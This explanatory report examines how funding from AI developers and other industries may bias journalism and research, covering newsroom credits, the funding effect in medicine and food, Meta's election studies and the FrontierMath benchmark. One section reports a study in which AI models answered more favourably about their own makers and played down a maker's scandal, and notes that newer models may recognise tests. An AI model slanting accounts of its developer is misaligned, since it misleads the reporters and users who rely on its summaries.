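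The formula assumes that the pairs are independent, which they are not. An outlet with a keen AI reporter will cover most events, and one without will miss most of them, so an outlet's twentieth decision adds less information than its first. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the required sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*, where *m* is the number of events per outlet and *ρ* measures how alike an outlet's decisions are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical.

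| Similarity of an outlet's decisions (*ρ*) | Outlets per group, 20 events each | Outlets per group, 100 events each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 4 |
| 0.05 | 38 | 23 |
| 0.10 | 56 | 42 |

Adding events soon stops helping. With a similarity of 0.05, the researchers would need about 20 outlets in each group however many events they studied. OpenAI's deals covered 160 outlets by early 2025, but those outlets belonged to only about 20 organisations, and outlets with the same owner may share policies and articles. If owners rather than editors set the tone, the researchers would have to count organisations instead of outlets, and 20 is barely enough.

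Comparing changes over time requires more pairs. If all pairs were independent, the researchers would need about 760 in each of four sets: signers before and after, and non-signers before and after. In practice they could use fewer, because comparing an outlet with itself controls for its lasting habits. They could also pool deals with OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and other developers, counting an event for an outlet only when it concerns the company that pays that outlet.

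The same design would work for Tarbell. Researchers could compare a newsroom's coverage before, during and after a fellowship. They should expect more coverage of AI while the fellow is there, so they would need to measure the balance of adverse stories between OpenAI and Anthropic, given what had happened at each company. They would also have to check accuracy. If fellows report more real faults without raising more false alarms, the funding has improved the coverage, whatever the funders' motives were.

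### Tools that favour their makers

Newsrooms that accept credits also use the developers' products, which could affect their journalism apart from any gratitude they feel. Robert Sanchez, one of the Axios reporters whose jobs OpenAI funds, used ChatGPT to draft a request for public records about AI in policing. Sanchez then used it to check the agency's response and found that three files were missing. ChatGPT helped Sanchez hold a public body to account, but a reporter might have more reason to worry about using it this way when the documents concern OpenAI.

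*Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) suggests that the worry is justified for some products. The study was preregistered, meaning the researchers recorded their hypotheses and methods before running the main tests. They collected 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies and asked 21 models made by those companies 25 kinds of question about them, such as whether an article was correct and how it reflected on the company. Other AI models then scored each answer for its language, content and completeness.

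A model might discuss its maker favourably because it discusses everyone favourably, or because its maker's scandals are minor. Finke and Casper therefore adjusted for how favourable each model was in general and how favourably models discussed each story. The resulting score measures how much extra favourability each company's models showed towards their own maker. A score of 0 means none, and 1 would mean entirely favourable answers about the maker and entirely unfavourable ones about everybody else.

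| Company | Extra favourability towards itself | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

The first four results are very unlikely to be due to chance, but the effects are modest on average. They are about a seventh of a point on the judges' five-point scale for OpenAI and about six-tenths of a point for xAI. Some individual answers were much more protective. When asked about a blog post on a GPT model that had invented grades for medical applicants, GPT-5.5 advised against taking any action aimed at OpenAI and against treating the matter as a scandal for the company.

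The AI judges could have favoured their own makers, but Finke and Casper found no sign that they did. Finke and Casper had relatively few stories about DeepSeek and Alibaba, so those results may not extend to other stories. The newest models were the least partial at all four companies with a clear effect. This may be real improvement, or newer models may be better at recognising a test.

The experiment does not show why the bias exists. A company might deliberately train its models to protect its reputation, or it might cause the bias by accident, for example by training them on its employees' flattering descriptions of it. Finke and Casper also consider whether a model could develop the bias by itself. For a newsroom, the cause matters less than how hard the bias is to spot. It showed up only across thousands of answers, so an editor reading one summary of a lawsuit against OpenAI would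 probably not notice a slightly softened phrase or a missing detail.

Finke and Casper advise journalists covering politically sensitive subjects to use either models from more than one company or no models at all. Free credits from a single developer make that advice harder to follow, because every competing product costs extra. A reporter covering OpenAI could reasonably use ChatGPT to find a missing file, then read the file without its help.

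## Do studies paid for by a company favour that company?

Studies that a company pays for tend to favour it. Researchers have measured this "funding effect" for decades in medicine, tobacco and food, where they can compare many sponsored studies with others on the same subject. The effect is modest across drug trials as a whole and much larger in research on tobacco and food. It comes partly from bias and partly from companies' choice of what to study.

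### Drug and device trials

In *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), written for Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues combined 75 papers that compared manufacturers' studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* (Sismondo, 2021).

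Studies paid for by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as others to find that the product worked (plausible range 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 50 out of 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 out of 100 company-funded studies would. If 50 of the independent studies reached a favourable conclusion, 67 of the company-funded ones would. Only four papers compared findings on side effects, too few to show whether funding made a difference.

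Some individual comparisons show a wider gap. *Randomised trials in context* describes an analysis of 546 registered drug trials. Outcomes were favourable in 85% of industry-sponsored trials and 50% of government-sponsored ones. Among trials with non-profit sponsors, the figure was 85% when industry had contributed and 62% when it had not.

Lundh and colleagues checked whether companies ran worse trials. They found no difference between company trials and others in how well they assigned patients at random, concealed the next assignment from staff or kept track of patients. Company trials were better at blinding, which keeps people in a trial from knowing who is receiving which treatment. A reader who relied on a standard quality checklist would therefore miss the bias. But company studies were less likely to draw conclusions that matched their results. If the conclusions matched the results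 in 90 out of 100 independent studies, they would match in about 75 out of 100 company studies.

Cochrane graded the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions, and its search for papers ended in 2015. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to writing trial plans, still cites the estimate as evidence that industry funding is associated with favourable conclusions.

### The same drugs with different sponsors

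A company might sponsor trials of better drugs, or compare its drugs with weaker ones, and either would widen the gap that Lundh and colleagues measured. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, avoided both problems by comparing trials of the same pairs of psychiatric drugs. For example, the drug company Wyeth paid for 14 trials of its antidepressant Effexor against a rival, Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12 of them. It did better in one of the three trials with other funding.

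In trials that involved the maker of the antidepressant paroxetine, 47% of patients on the drug improved substantially, compared with 31% on a placebo, a difference of 16 percentage points. In trials without the maker, the figures were 25% and 23%, a difference of 2 points.

Oostrom found that, across 509 published trials, a maker's involvement in a trial increased its drug's measured advantage by about half the average advantage. It also made the drug 28 percentage points more likely to perform best in the trial. The effect was about 40% smaller when Oostrom gave larger trials more weight, and it was not statistically significant for antipsychotics alone. Oostrom counted a drug as sponsored even if the only link was an author's declared financial tie to its maker, but leaving out those cases changed the results little.

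Trials that compare two companies' drugs offer a particularly good test, because any bias should favour whichever company paid. Oostrom found a larger effect when comparing industry-funded trials with each other than when comparing them with independent trials. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons*, a study of statins by Bero and colleagues, found that among industry-funded trials, the odds of a result in favour of the drug under test were about 20 times as high if its maker had paid. The plausible range was 4 to 93 times, so the direction of the effect is much clearer than its size.

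### How the bias enters a trial

A company can make its drug look better by testing it against a weak competitor. Suppose a new drug helps 50% of patients, the best existing drug helps 55% and an older one helps 40%. A perfectly run trial against the older drug will show that the new one is better, even though it is worse than the best existing drug. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview in which most industry-funded trials compared the company's drug with a placebo, another of its own drugs or a different dose of the same drug. A doctor could not use any of these comparisons to decide whether to prescribe a competitor's drug instead.

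The dose and the choice of patients can also decide the result. In 1996 an independent analysis concluded that the herbal remedy St John's wort helped people with mild to moderately severe depression. Pfizer, which sold the antidepressant Zoloft, later ran its own trial and concluded that the herb did not work for major depression. The trial's researchers said earlier studies had compared the herb with inadequate doses of antidepressants. Critics replied that Pfizer's patients were seriously depressed and that even the herb's strongest advocates did not expect it to help them. Oostrom, who recounts the dispute, found that dose, trial length and type of patient explained little of the sponsorship effect in trials of the same drugs, though the data did not cover every aspect of trial design.

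Researchers can also change which outcome they emphasise after seeing the data. A useless drug with a 5% chance of appearing to work on any one measure has about a 40% chance of appearing to work on at least one of ten unrelated measures. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes company trials, including trials of the epilepsy drug gabapentin, whose published reports differed from their plans. Lundh and colleagues did not find that companies reported outcomes more selectively than other sponsors, so selective reporting may not explain much of the overall gap.

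Unpublished trials seem to be the main reason that company-funded studies favour the company, at least for psychiatric drugs. Oostrom found 77 trials that had never appeared in a journal. Companies were more likely to publish a trial if their drug had done well, while results made little difference to publication for drugs without a sponsor. Adding the 77 trials reduced the sponsorship effect by about 20%. Many more trials were probably missing, so Oostrom also estimated the effect by assuming that researchers had run four trials for every one in the sample, and that the missing trials resembled the 77. Under those assumptions, the sponsorship effect fell by about 90%. This estimate is rough because it relies on a guess about what the missing trials found.

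### What trial registration has fixed

Researchers register a trial by entering its plan in a public database before they enrol the first patient, so that others can notice if the results never appear or the main outcome changes. Since 2005 a group of leading medical journals has refused to publish unregistered trials.

The sponsorship effect fell by about 70% in trials published after 2005. Among registered trials it was close to zero, but these made up only 12% of the sample, so the estimate is imprecise. Oostrom could not fully separate the effect of registration from that of other demands for openness that journals and regulators were making in those years.

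Registration reveals that a trial exists, but researchers may still not report its results. Of 163 antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010, only 23% had results in Oostrom's sample. A 2007 US law requires many trials to report results within a year of finishing. By a 2020 estimate that Oostrom cites, fewer than half complied, and regulators had never fined anyone. Many drugs still in use also won approval before any of these rules existed.

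Companies now publish their trial plans more often than their data. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 industry-sponsored trials, of which 359 had a full plan available but only five had data directly available. The results favoured the sponsor in 90% of trials with a public plan and 84% of those without one. These high rates don't prove bias, because a trial is more likely to be widely cited if the treatment works. But a company can publish its plan and still test its treatment against a weak competitor named in that plan.

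### Tobacco, sugary drinks and meat

The gap is wider in research on tobacco and food. Barnes and Bero (1998) examined 106 review articles about passive smoking, published between 1980 and 1995. The odds of concluding that passive smoking was harmless were 88 times as high for reviewers with ties to the tobacco industry, according to the BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions*. The difference in probability is smaller. If 10% of independent reviews had found passive smoking harmless, odds 88 times as high would mean that about 91% of industry-linked reviews did, or nine times the share. Three-quarters of the articles did not disclose who had funded them.

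Reviews and studies of food show a similar pattern. *Financial Conflicts of Interest and Reporting Bias* (Bes-Rastrollo, Schulze and colleagues, 2013) covers 17 reviews of whether sugary drinks cause weight gain. *Is Meat Industry Affiliation Associated With Study Conclusion in Nutrition Research?* (Teimouri, Sievert and colleagues, 2026) covers 500 publications on meat and health. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship* (Mandrioli, Kearns and Bero, 2016) covers 31 reviews of artificially sweetened drinks and weight.

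| Subject | Finding that suits the industry | With industry funding or ties | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sugary drinks | No clear link with weight gain | 5 of 6 (83%) | 2 of 12 (17%) |
| Meat | Favourable conclusion about health | 47 of 63 (75%) | 38 of 367 (10%) |
| Artificial sweeteners | Favourable results on weight | 3 of 4 (75%) | 1 of 23 (4%) |

The sugary-drinks comparison is small, so its plausible range is wide, from 1.3 to 19 times as likely. But the researchers who classified the conclusions did not know who had paid for the reviews. All five reviews with ties to sugar or soft-drink companies, or their trade associations, failed to find a clear link. The one review of the six that did find a clear link had a tie to the Institute for Public Health and Water Research. Most of the industry-linked reviews called the evidence inconclusive, not the drinks harmless, which may be enough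 for a company that wants to avoid regulation.

A difference between two groups of reviews does not show which group is right, and independent researchers can be biased too. In this case, Bes-Rastrollo and colleagues cite later evidence, including the two largest and best randomised trials in children, that sugary drinks do contribute to weight gain.

There are more meat studies, but they cover more varied questions. A trade association might pay for research on the protein in lean beef while a university studies bacon and cancer, and both could report their findings accurately. After Teimouri and colleagues adjusted for the type and quality of study, the odds of a favourable conclusion were still 16 times as high for studies with any industry tie as for those without one, but they did not adjust for the kind of meat or disease. Only three of the 63 studies with industry funding reported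 that the sponsor took an active part in design or analysis.

Funding from competitors also appears to bias research. Competing industries paid for four of the sweetener reviews, and all four reached unfavourable conclusions. Authors' own financial ties mattered too. Of the 23 reviews without industry sponsorship, only one had favourable results, but 15 had favourable conclusions. *Correction* (Mandrioli, Kearns and Bero, 2020) gives a final count of 18 favourable conclusions among the 22 reviews by authors with financial ties to the food industry, compared with one among the nine by authors without such ties.

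### Steering the questions

Comparing studies' results misses the influence a company has on which questions researchers ask. Alice Fabbri and colleagues reviewed 36 papers on this influence in 2018, and the University of Sydney's *Why industry influence on research agendas must be addressed* (2018) summarises the findings. In 19 of the papers, researchers compared the topics of sponsored studies with those of other studies and found that industry tends to fund work on products and activities it can sell. Medical companies favour research on drugs and devices. Food companies favour research on single nutrients over whole diets, which lets them advertise a manufactured product as healthy because it contains the right nutrient.

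Seven more papers used internal documents from tobacco, alcohol, sugar and mining companies. The documents showed that companies set research agendas to support their policy positions and protect themselves from lawsuits, then promoted them through conferences and committees. The remaining ten papers drew on researchers' own accounts. Researchers disagreed about how much say industry should have, and those who accepted industry money tended to be more comfortable with it.

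A separate study looked at research funded by food companies, but only Coca-Cola and a research centre belonging to the chocolate maker Mars had disclosed enough detail to analyse. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* reports that about 40% of their projects were about physical activity and 10% were about highly processed food. Each exercise study might be sound, but together they draw attention away from what people eat and drink.

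Outsiders can seldom see how a company makes such choices. *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study* is about an industry-funded study of second-hand smoke. It notes that researchers could examine the industry's methods only because millions of pages of its internal documents had become public.

### When the gap shrinks or disappears

A late-stage industry trial typically costs about $21 million, according to an estimate in *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, so companies try to drop weak drugs before that stage. Suppose 50 of 100 drugs work, and early trials let through 80% of the drugs that work and 20% of those that don't. Then 40 of the 50 drugs that reach late-stage trials work, so most of those trials should succeed even without bias.

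*P-hacking in Clinical Trials and How Incentives Shape the Distribution of Results* tested this explanation by following drugs from one trial stage to the next. Dropping weak drugs early accounted for almost all of the excess of significant late-stage results at large companies, but not at small ones. Oostrom found that companies test drugs that are more effective, but this cannot explain why the same drug does better against the same competitor when its maker pays for the trial.

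Some comparisons find little or no gap. *Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates* found almost identical treatment effects in cardiovascular trials with and without industry funding. But companies had helped fund 88% of the trials, leaving too few others for a precise comparison. In *The Impact of Industry Funding on Randomized Controlled Trials of Biologic Therapies*, 85% of industry-funded trials met their main goal, compared with 67% of the rest. The gap was smaller when trials were grouped by type of comparison, at 85% to 71% for trials against another active treatment and 89% to 80% for trials against a placebo or nothing. Neither of these smaller gaps was statistically significant, but the groups were small, so bias may remain.

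*Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found that animal studies of statins reported larger benefits when they had no industry sponsorship. A likely reason is that a company uses animal studies to decide whether to pay for human trials, and would lose money if the results were misleading. University researchers may gain more from publishing a striking result. Even so, 18 of the 19 industry-sponsored studies reached favourable conclusions, compared with 21 of 28 others. Macleod (2014), in *Some Salt with Your Statin, Professor?*, accepts that industry's clinical trials exaggerate benefits on average, but warns against condemning the whole industry because of an average.

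### When sponsored research has been reliable

Sponsored research has been most trustworthy when the sponsor needed a correct answer for its own decisions, as in the animal studies, or had less freedom to shape and select the results. Among the statin trials, those with good blinding were less likely to have a significant result in favour of the drug being tested. Among the psychiatric trials, the sponsorship effect nearly disappeared in those registered in advance. These are associations, and careful sponsors may be more likely to use good blinding and register their trials in advance.

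A statement that the sponsor stayed out of the work offers limited reassurance. Food companies or their associations paid for four of the sugary-drinks reviews. Three of these reported that the funder had no role in choosing studies, assessing them or interpreting the results, but at least two of the three still reached the conclusion that suited the industry. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting trials, advises authors to state exactly what the funder did in design, analysis and writing. This helps readers judge a study, but it does not reveal trials the funder never published.

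A stronger check is to repeat an analysis using only the independent studies. *Electronic cigarettes for smoking cessation*, a 2025 Cochrane review, includes studies funded by tobacco and vaping companies, but reached the same conclusions without them. The check works only if enough independent studies exist. In the cardiovascular trials, removing the 88% with industry funding would have left little to analyse.

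## How far does research on AI depend on the developers?

Readers who distrust company-funded drug trials can often rely on other trials instead. That is harder in AI because developers employ many of the researchers, publish the most widely cited papers, and control the models and user data that outside researchers need. Social media research faced the same problem earlier, and its ties to industry are better documented.

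### Meta's election studies

In 2020 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, worked with outside academics to study how its platforms affected people during the US presidential election. Some users deactivated their accounts. Others saw posts with the newest first, instead of in the order Facebook's algorithm chose, or stopped seeing reshared posts. Nobody could have run these experiments without Meta. The first four papers came out in July 2023, and the changes to people's feeds had not reduced polarisation.

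Meta paid for the project, but the academics took no money from it. They had the final say on how to design the studies and interpret the results. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) describes them as having full operational and intellectual independence.

Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, was the independent observer of the Meta 2020 US election research partnership and spent more than 500 hours watching its meetings. He judged the research rigorous and trustworthy, but called the arrangement "independence by permission" and did not recommend it as a model. In an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, he explained what Meta had controlled.

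Meta could veto work on privacy or legal grounds, and it would not let the academics invent and test new designs for its platforms. By refusing payment, the academics avoided depending on Meta for money, but they became more dependent on its staff to work with the data. Researchers who become temporary Meta employees can work with the raw data themselves, while these academics could only check the code and watch Meta's staff run it on a shared screen.

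The researchers also had to know what to ask for. One team requested data on who follows whom, and Meta refused. After *Science* had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher said the team could have had network data, since another group on the project was using a different kind. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was a misunderstanding or a sign that Meta's staff answered questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, as former employees had suggested.

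Meta's researchers recommended finishing the experiments first, and had told Wagner that the experimental papers were probably the least likely to show large effects. The academics agreed. The order also had an innocent reason, since experiments are quicker to analyse than studies that combine several kinds of data. The early headlines suggested that Facebook had not ruined politics, and Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, presented the results as further evidence that the company's platforms do little political harm. Wagner and *Science* thought Clegg had gone too far.

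### What changed during the experiment

One of the four papers, by Andrew Guess and colleagues, compared Facebook's normal algorithmic feed with a chronological one from 24 September to 23 December 2020. The share of posts from untrustworthy sources was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed, so the algorithm seemed to protect users against misinformation.

But Facebook's feed was unusual during those months. Meta made 63 emergency changes around the election, some to limit false claims of voter fraud, and the paper did not report them. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) estimated from separate Facebook data that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% after election day.

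A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose the algorithmic feed contained 59 untrustworthy posts for every 100 in the chronological feed, a gap of 41%. If the emergency changes had cut the algorithmic figure by 24% throughout the experiment, it would have been about 78 without them, and the gap would have been 22%. If the cut applied only from election day onward, a period covering a little over half the experiment, the gap without the changes would have been about 32%. Both estimates assume that the changes did not affect the chronological feed. They also mix two definitions of untrustworthy content, because Bagchi and colleagues counted links to low-rated news sites, while Guess and colleagues counted posts by users whom others had reported.

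Guess and colleagues stand by their results, and had warned in the paper that a different algorithm might have produced different results. Nothing suggests that Meta made the changes to influence the study, but outsiders still can't work out what the changes did. Jackson, who helped write a leaked congressional memo, reports in *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (2024) that the memo describes only 12 of the 63 changes.

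The academics studying Meta's product had registered their plans in advance, as drug researchers do, but Meta was free to change the product without telling anyone. An AI developer can likewise adjust a model's hidden instructions or filters during an outside experiment, and the researchers may notice only that their results have shifted.

Bagchi and colleagues relied on data from Meta, although the company had no part in their study. When they wrote, Facebook had not updated that dataset since 2022, so nobody could use it to repeat the check for a later election.

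### Ties that papers don't mention

The Meta project was unusually open about who paid. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals to see how common ties to industry are elsewhere. They searched public records for authors who had worked for Meta, Google, Microsoft or X, received money from them, or written papers with their staff. They counted a tie if it fell within the journal's disclosure period, which is three to five years.

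| Tie to a social media company | Share of the 295 papers |
|---|---|
| An author works for one | 8% |
| The authors declare a competing interest | 13% |
| A reader could find a tie somewhere in the paper | 20% |
| Public records show a tie | 49% |

Of the 227 papers that declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie to industry that Bak-Coleman and colleagues could find. Among papers with an academic editor, 35% had an editor with a recent industry tie, and none of the published papers mentioned it. The researchers estimate that about 80% of the papers had a tie through an author, an editor or a reviewer. This estimate is less certain than the other figures because they had to assume that anonymous reviewers resemble the 82 who agreed to be named.

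A tie does not necessarily mean influence. Having once written a paper with a Microsoft employee counts as one, and a paper with ten authors is in the tied group if just one of them has a tie. Only 21% of authors had any tie, but the ties were concentrated among the most prominent. A tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of all the years of funding and collaboration, and almost all authors with six or more papers in these journals had a tie.

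The count probably misses many payments. The researchers checked editors' CVs and found that public records had revealed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor. Two of the four authors, Jevin West and Carl Bergstrom, disclose modest links of their own, as members of a research centre that has received money and computing credits from Microsoft.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that industry ties were more common than average in research on why people share false news, and less common in research on how the platforms themselves work. This fits the worry that industry money directs attention towards users' mistakes and away from the product, but companies may also just work with scientists who already study users. Papers with ties received about twice as much attention as the rest from other scientists, policymakers and the press. The study did not test whether those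 papers reached conclusions more favourable to the companies, so it did not measure the kind of funding effect seen in medicine.

### From social media to AI

In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compared the way large technology companies fund universities with the way tobacco companies once did. The comparison helps show how grants can buy goodwill and help a company find sympathetic academics. It is less fair as an account of motive. Tobacco companies paid for research to cast doubt on evidence that their product killed people, whereas AI developers pay for a great deal of ordinary computer science and publish some of the best-known work on the dangers of their own models. Still, the case of the heart drugs showed that a funder can distort a field without bad motives.

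Hiring may matter more than grants. By 2019 more than two-thirds of AI researchers worked in industry, up from less than half in 2001, according to a study by the economist Ufuk Akcigit and colleagues described in the Brazilian magazine Exame's *Empresas de IA estão contratando os melhores economistas do mundo* (2026). Economists are now moving to industry too. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have recruited well-known professors, and even fairly junior posts at AI companies can pay $300,000 a year. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT, hopes the companies don't want economists merely to promote company views.

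Developers' papers are also cited far more often than universities' papers. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared papers on generative AI from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six leading American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. When a paper had authors from several institutions, each institution received a proportional share of it. The universities produced 3,578 papers and the companies 1,527, but the companies' papers had 119,845 citations and the universities' had 78,858. Company papers averaged 78 citations each, compared with 22 for university papers.

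Citations partly reflect quality, and a company with enormous computing power can run experiments that a university can't. Citations also show whose questions other researchers take up.

### What companies and universities leave unstudied

Strauss and colleagues wanted to know who studies AI products once people are using them. They searched titles and abstracts for words connected with eight areas where mistakes could do serious harm. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers fell into any of them. The five largest areas are below.

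| Area | University papers | Share of all university papers | Company papers | Share of all company papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 1.5% | 9 | 0.6% |
| Misinformation | 53 | 1.5% | 8 | 0.5% |
| Finance | 36 | 1.0% | 9 | 0.6% |
| Accuracy, such as invented facts and coding errors | 28 | 0.8% | 24 | 1.6% |
| Effects on behaviour, such as persuasion and flattery | 16 | 0.4% | 6 | 0.4% |

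The companies devoted about twice as large a share of their papers to accuracy as the universities did. An obvious reason is that customers dislike invented facts, so a developer benefits from studying them honestly. A developer has less to gain from publishing evidence that its chatbot is addictive. Strauss and colleagues found no paper from either group on addiction or people forming relationships with chatbots, even though families were already suing Character.AI over harm to teenagers.

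Both groups devoted the same small share of their research to behaviour, so company incentives can't be the whole explanation. University researchers also lack the data to study it. A developer can see millions of conversations and which users return late at night, but an academic must recruit volunteers or rely on the few public collections of chats.

The companies concentrated on training models to behave well and testing them before release, while universities did most of the research on bias against particular groups. Strauss and colleagues attribute the companies' choices partly to commercial pressure and partly to a philosophy that puts more emphasis on future catastrophes than on present harms, but their data can't separate the two influences.

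A keyword search would miss a paper on loneliness that never used words like "addictive" or "persuasion", and it would count a paper about a model's usefulness to hospitals as research in a risky area. The data stop in March 2025 and exclude the long safety reports that developers publish with new models. Strauss and colleagues also used OpenAI's model o3-mini to help decide which papers were about safety, so the study itself depended in a small way on a developer.

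### The economists who left OpenAI

A company's own researchers can study data that outsiders never see, but the company decides what they publish. In December 2025 four people told *Wired* anonymously that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on the harm AI might do to the economy. They said this reluctance had contributed to at least two departures from its economic research team. The team had belonged to a larger group that OpenAI broke up in October 2024, when the group's leader, Miles Brundage, left the company (Fortune, 2024).

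One of the economists, Tom Cunningham, described in a farewell message a tension between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. He now works at METR, the nonprofit that examines OpenAI's models, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*.

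OpenAI replied that it had hired a chief economist and widened the team's work to cover AI's benefits and its effects on society. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, urged staff to act as a responsible leader and take responsibility for outcomes, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. A company can reasonably be asked to take responsibility for outcomes, but that is a different job from reporting whatever the data show. A researcher who finds that a product is destroying jobs only has to report it, whether or not anyone has a remedy.

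OpenAI has continued to publish on the subject since then. *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) sorts 921 occupations, covering 148 million American jobs, by whether they face automation, reorganisation, growth or little change. It also reports that early evidence does not show a simple pattern of workers losing their jobs to AI. OpenAI published it in the global affairs section of its website, alongside its policy work. In November 2026 the company followed it with *Work at the Frontier*, which it produced with Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. That study reports larger budgets and more hours for AI-related freelance projects, a finding that favours both companies.

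These publications show that OpenAI is willing to discuss job losses, but not whether it has shelved a more worrying paper. The best evidence of that would be a register of the studies that OpenAI's economists start and what became of each.

In June 2026 OpenAI also launched a fund for outside economists to do independent research on AI's effects on workers and businesses, according to Republic World's *OpenAI Wants Economists to Study AI's Real Impact on Jobs and Businesses*. Whether the research is independent will depend on terms such as who chooses the questions, who holds the data and whether OpenAI can delay a paper.

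### FrontierMath

Epoch AI is a nonprofit that tracks progress in AI. In November 2024 it announced FrontierMath, a benchmark, or set of problems used to compare models. Its original mathematics problems were so hard that specialists might need hours or days for each one. Its value depended on secrecy, since a model that had seen the answers in training could repeat them.

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved more than 25% of Epoch's math problems, compared with about 2% for other models. In a revised version of its paper released the same day, Epoch thanked OpenAI for its support. Until then, the public had not known that OpenAI was involved. More than 60 mathematicians had contributed, and most believed that only Epoch would use their problems, according to The Decoder.

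A post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, drew attention to the arrangement. Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu replied that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark or that it had most of the problems and solutions. He called the secrecy a mistake and said Epoch should have negotiated harder. OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train its models on the material.

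Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* gave a fuller account. OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. It also needed permission to name OpenAI in public, which it requested before the November announcement and received shortly before the launch of o3. The contract did not stop Epoch from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, but Epoch told only some of them.

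OpenAI staff denied training o3 on the problems or using them to guide its development. But a developer can gain from a benchmark without training on it. Suppose a company has 20 versions of a model, each able to solve 20% of 300 problems on average. Luck moves each score by a couple of percentage points, and if it affects each version independently, the best of the 20 will typically score about 24%. The company could choose that version and announce its score in good faith. Versions of the same model tend to succeed on the same problems, so the real advantage would usually be smaller, but competitors without the problems wouldn't have it.

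The usual protection is a held-out set of problems that the developer hasn't seen. Besiroglu first implied that Epoch already had one, but Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said the team was still developing it. The economist Paul Romer complained about the confusion (Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*). Epoch then explained that it was finishing a set of 50 problems and that OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions.

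So when OpenAI announced its record, nobody outside the company could confirm it. In April 2025, Epoch tested the public version of o3 and reported a score of about 10% (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*). The first score may have been accurate, because OpenAI had tested an earlier version of the model and the problem set had since changed. Still, Epoch was willing to publish a result that embarrassed its funder.

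Later results showed no sign that OpenAI's access had inflated its scores. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that, of the 48 test problems in the hardest group, OpenAI had 28 and Epoch withheld 20. Over two attempts, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved five of the withheld problems (25%) and three of those OpenAI had (11%). If OpenAI had trained on the solutions, the model should have done better on the problems OpenAI had. Eight solved problems are too few to be conclusive, however, and the withheld problems may have been easier.

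A more basic fault was that some of the benchmark's answers were wrong. People had compared models on it for a year and a half before Epoch released a new version in June 2026. That version dealt with errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Keeping the answers secret from developers had also kept them from outside mathematicians who might have spotted the mistakes.

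### What Epoch changed, and who pays for it now

Epoch promised to disclose any company's funding and data access to contributors and the public from the start. It also changed the design of its next benchmark, launched in July 2026. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes this benchmark as a collection of unsolved problems that Epoch alone owns. Nobody knows the answers, so no developer can train on them. Computer programs check the proposed solutions, and anyone can buy access to these programs. OpenAI was the only buyer at launch, so it could check its own attempts whenever it liked, but a solution to an unsolved problem is worth having however many attempts it took.

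Epoch AI now publishes its larger donations and clients in *Funders*. The donations with stated amounts total about $50 million since 2022. Coefficient Giving, the main funder of the Tarbell fellowships for journalists, gave $47.8 million of that, or 96%, including $22.7 million in October 2026. Epoch has also done paid work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. Its work for OpenAI in 2026 included an audit of FrontierMath's data. Epoch doesn't say how much the companies paid.

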